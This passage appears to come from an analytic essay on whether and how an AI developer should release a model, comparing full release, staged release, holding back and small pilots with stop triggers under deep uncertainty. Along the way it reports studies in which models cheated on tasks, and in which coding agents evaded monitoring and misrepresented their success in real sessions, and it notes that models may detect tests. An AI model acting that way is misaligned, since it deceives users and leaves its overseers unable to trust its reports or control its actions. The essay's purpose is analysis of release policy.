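At an outcome threshold of 0, the robustness of holding back falls from unlimited to 4, because its value reaches zero at u = 5. Staged release has a robustness of 13, so it replaces holding back as the best choice under info-gap theory at that threshold. Under robust optimization, holding back is now best only when h is above 19, up from 11.

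A developer could easily abuse this argument. Subtracting 2u only from holding back assumes that the developer's release would take users away from rivals' models. If rivals would do the same harm anyway, the developer should subtract 2u from all three options. The robustness at a threshold of 0 is then about 3.5 for full release, 9 for staged release and 4 for holding back. Robust optimization gives the same choices as in the original example because the differences between the options haven't changed.

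A release could plausibly replace a worse model in some cases. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of Gray Swan's runs, so someone who switched from it to Astra would probably see far less cheating. But this reasoning applies only to harms that rivals' models can already cause. If a new model is the first that can help with some kind of attack, holding it back prevents those attacks until a rival catches up. Every developer can also claim that its rivals will release anyway, and the claim becomes true if they all act on it.

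Regulators face a similar problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma" and Xavier (2026) discusses in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*. A government that acts early may lock in weak or badly judged rules, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

### Starting with a tenth of the release

Instead of fixing the size of the release at the start, a developer could run a pilot with 10 percent of full release, find out what u is, and then expand to everyone or stop. If holding back is again worth a steady 10 points, piloting and then stopping is worth:

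0.1 × (100 - 20u) + 0.9 × 10 = 19 - 2u

Expanding brings the total to 100 - 20u, so the developer should expand if u is below 4.5 and stop if it is higher. The plan stays at or above zero up to u = 9.5. Its robustness at a threshold of 0 is therefore 8.5, compared with 4 for releasing fully at once. If the pilot covers a share s of full release, the formula is:

robustness at Rc = 0: 3.5 + 0.5 / s

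A pilot with 30 percent of full release has a robustness of about 5.2, and one with 1 percent has 53.5.

Being able to stop helps only when the threshold is low. Whenever the developer has reason to stop, stopping yields less than 10 points, so at a threshold of 40 the plan is no more robust than full release. The developer gains more if it can also switch to staged release with safeguards after the pilot.

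| Plan | Value at the estimate | Robustness at Rc = 40 | Robustness at Rc = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release at once | 80 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% of full release, then expand or stop | 80 | 2 | 8.5 |
| 10% of full release, then the best of A, B and C | 80 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| Staged release with safeguards at once | 65 | 5 | 13 |
| 10% of staged release, then the best of A, B and C | 78.5 | 5 | 31 |

The last plan looks best because it gives up only 1.5 points at the estimate for much more robustness. But a pilot with safeguards and selected users may exclude the people who would show how harmful a full release could be, so the developer may learn less from a safer pilot. The table also leaves out any loss from waiting for the results.

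The pilot's benefit depends on it revealing the true value of u. If it showed only half that value, the developer would expand whenever the true u was below 9, even though a full release has negative value once u exceeds 5. The robustness at a threshold of 0 would fall back to 4, the same as without a pilot.

Pilots are good at revealing common problems. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously evaded monitoring in about 2 percent of them and seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent. At those rates, a pilot with 1,000 sessions would produce about 20 cases of each. Real sessions also contain fewer cues that a model could use to detect a test.

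Rare harms are much harder to catch. If a full release would cause ten severe incidents in some period, a pilot with a tenth of the use would cause one on average and would have a 37 percent chance of causing none. A pilot with 1 percent of the use would have about a 90 percent chance of causing none. The small pilot's robustness of 53.5 therefore means little for this kind of harm, since the developer would probably see nothing wrong and expand.

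### Harm that stopping can't undo

The calculation also assumes that a tenth of the use causes a tenth of the harm. This is reasonable for bad advice, but a single malicious user can do enormous damage. Suppose half the harm from full release (10u points) comes from a few users who would all get access during the pilot. At u = 5, stopping after the pilot would leave the developer at -36 points, while expanding would leave it at 0. Most of the avoidable harm has happened by the end of the pilot, and the robustness at a threshold of 0 is again 4. For this kind of harm, the developer needs protection before the pilot begins.

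Economists analyse decisions like these with real-options theory. An investor who can postpone an investment but can't undo it should usually require more than a small expected profit, because investing now gives up the chance to learn more first. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies the idea to a firm that can install AI now, run a pilot, or wait for better AI.

The numbers in this model are invented. Installing AI costs 15 and earns 10 in the first period. In the second period, the best available AI will earn either 12 or 28, with equal probability. A firm that installed AI in the first period gets only a quarter of the improvement, so it earns 12.5 on average in the second. A firm that waited can see how good the new AI is and install it only if it is worth the cost. A pilot costs 2, and what the firm learns from it raises the earnings of any later system by half.

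| What the best AI will earn | Install now | Wait | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or 28 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 13 |
| 4 or 36 (more uncertainty) | 7.5 | 10.5 | 17.5 |
| 16 or 32 (faster progress) | 8.5 | 9 | 19 |

More uncertainty raises the value of waiting and piloting, but not of installing now, because a firm that hasn't committed can choose not to install if the results are bad and still profit if they are good. Faster progress also makes waiting better than installing when the installed system can't use most later improvements, even though it makes AI more valuable. Tewari calls this the AI waiting paradox. Tewari also proves that a pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of the skills it builds is greater than its cost.

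The case for waiting is weaker for a developer than for the firm in Tewari's model, which loses nothing while it waits and faces no competition. If holding back is worth 10 - 2u to a developer, more uncertainty about u makes waiting riskier too. The firm also learns how good future AI is just by letting time pass, whereas a developer learns about u only from better tests or some real use. Tewari also compares expected values, which require probabilities that are missing under deep uncertainty. The calculation for the 10 percent pilot keeps the idea that a later choice can be valuable, but doesn't use probabilities.

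### Deciding in advance when to stop

Tewari cites a warning by the management researchers Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that not every sequence of decisions contains a real option. The right to choose later must be credible, and the possible loss must be limited. A company may intend to stop a pilot if it goes badly, but by then paying customers and a rival about to launch may make it hard to stop.

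Xavier proposes that public institutions set "if-then" triggers beforehand, so that particular incidents or new capabilities automatically lead to tighter access, an independent review or suspension. Institutions would also classify each use of AI by how reversible its errors are, and review their rules on a fixed schedule, such as every three or six months. The framework is meant to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, but Xavier hasn't tested it in practice.

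In the release example, the trigger would stop the pilot if u is above 4.5. The trigger has to work quickly, because a pilot that started at 10 percent of full release and doubled every month would reach 80 percent by the first three-monthly review. Stopping then would give a robustness of only 4.1 at a threshold of 0, barely more than releasing fully at once.

The trigger should also allow for errors in the pilot's results. If the developer suspects that the pilot shows only half the true u, it can stop at a measured 2.25 instead of 4.5, which restores the robustness of 8.5 if the suspicion is right. But if the pilot is accurate and u is 3, the developer stops and gets 13 points, when expanding would have earned 40.
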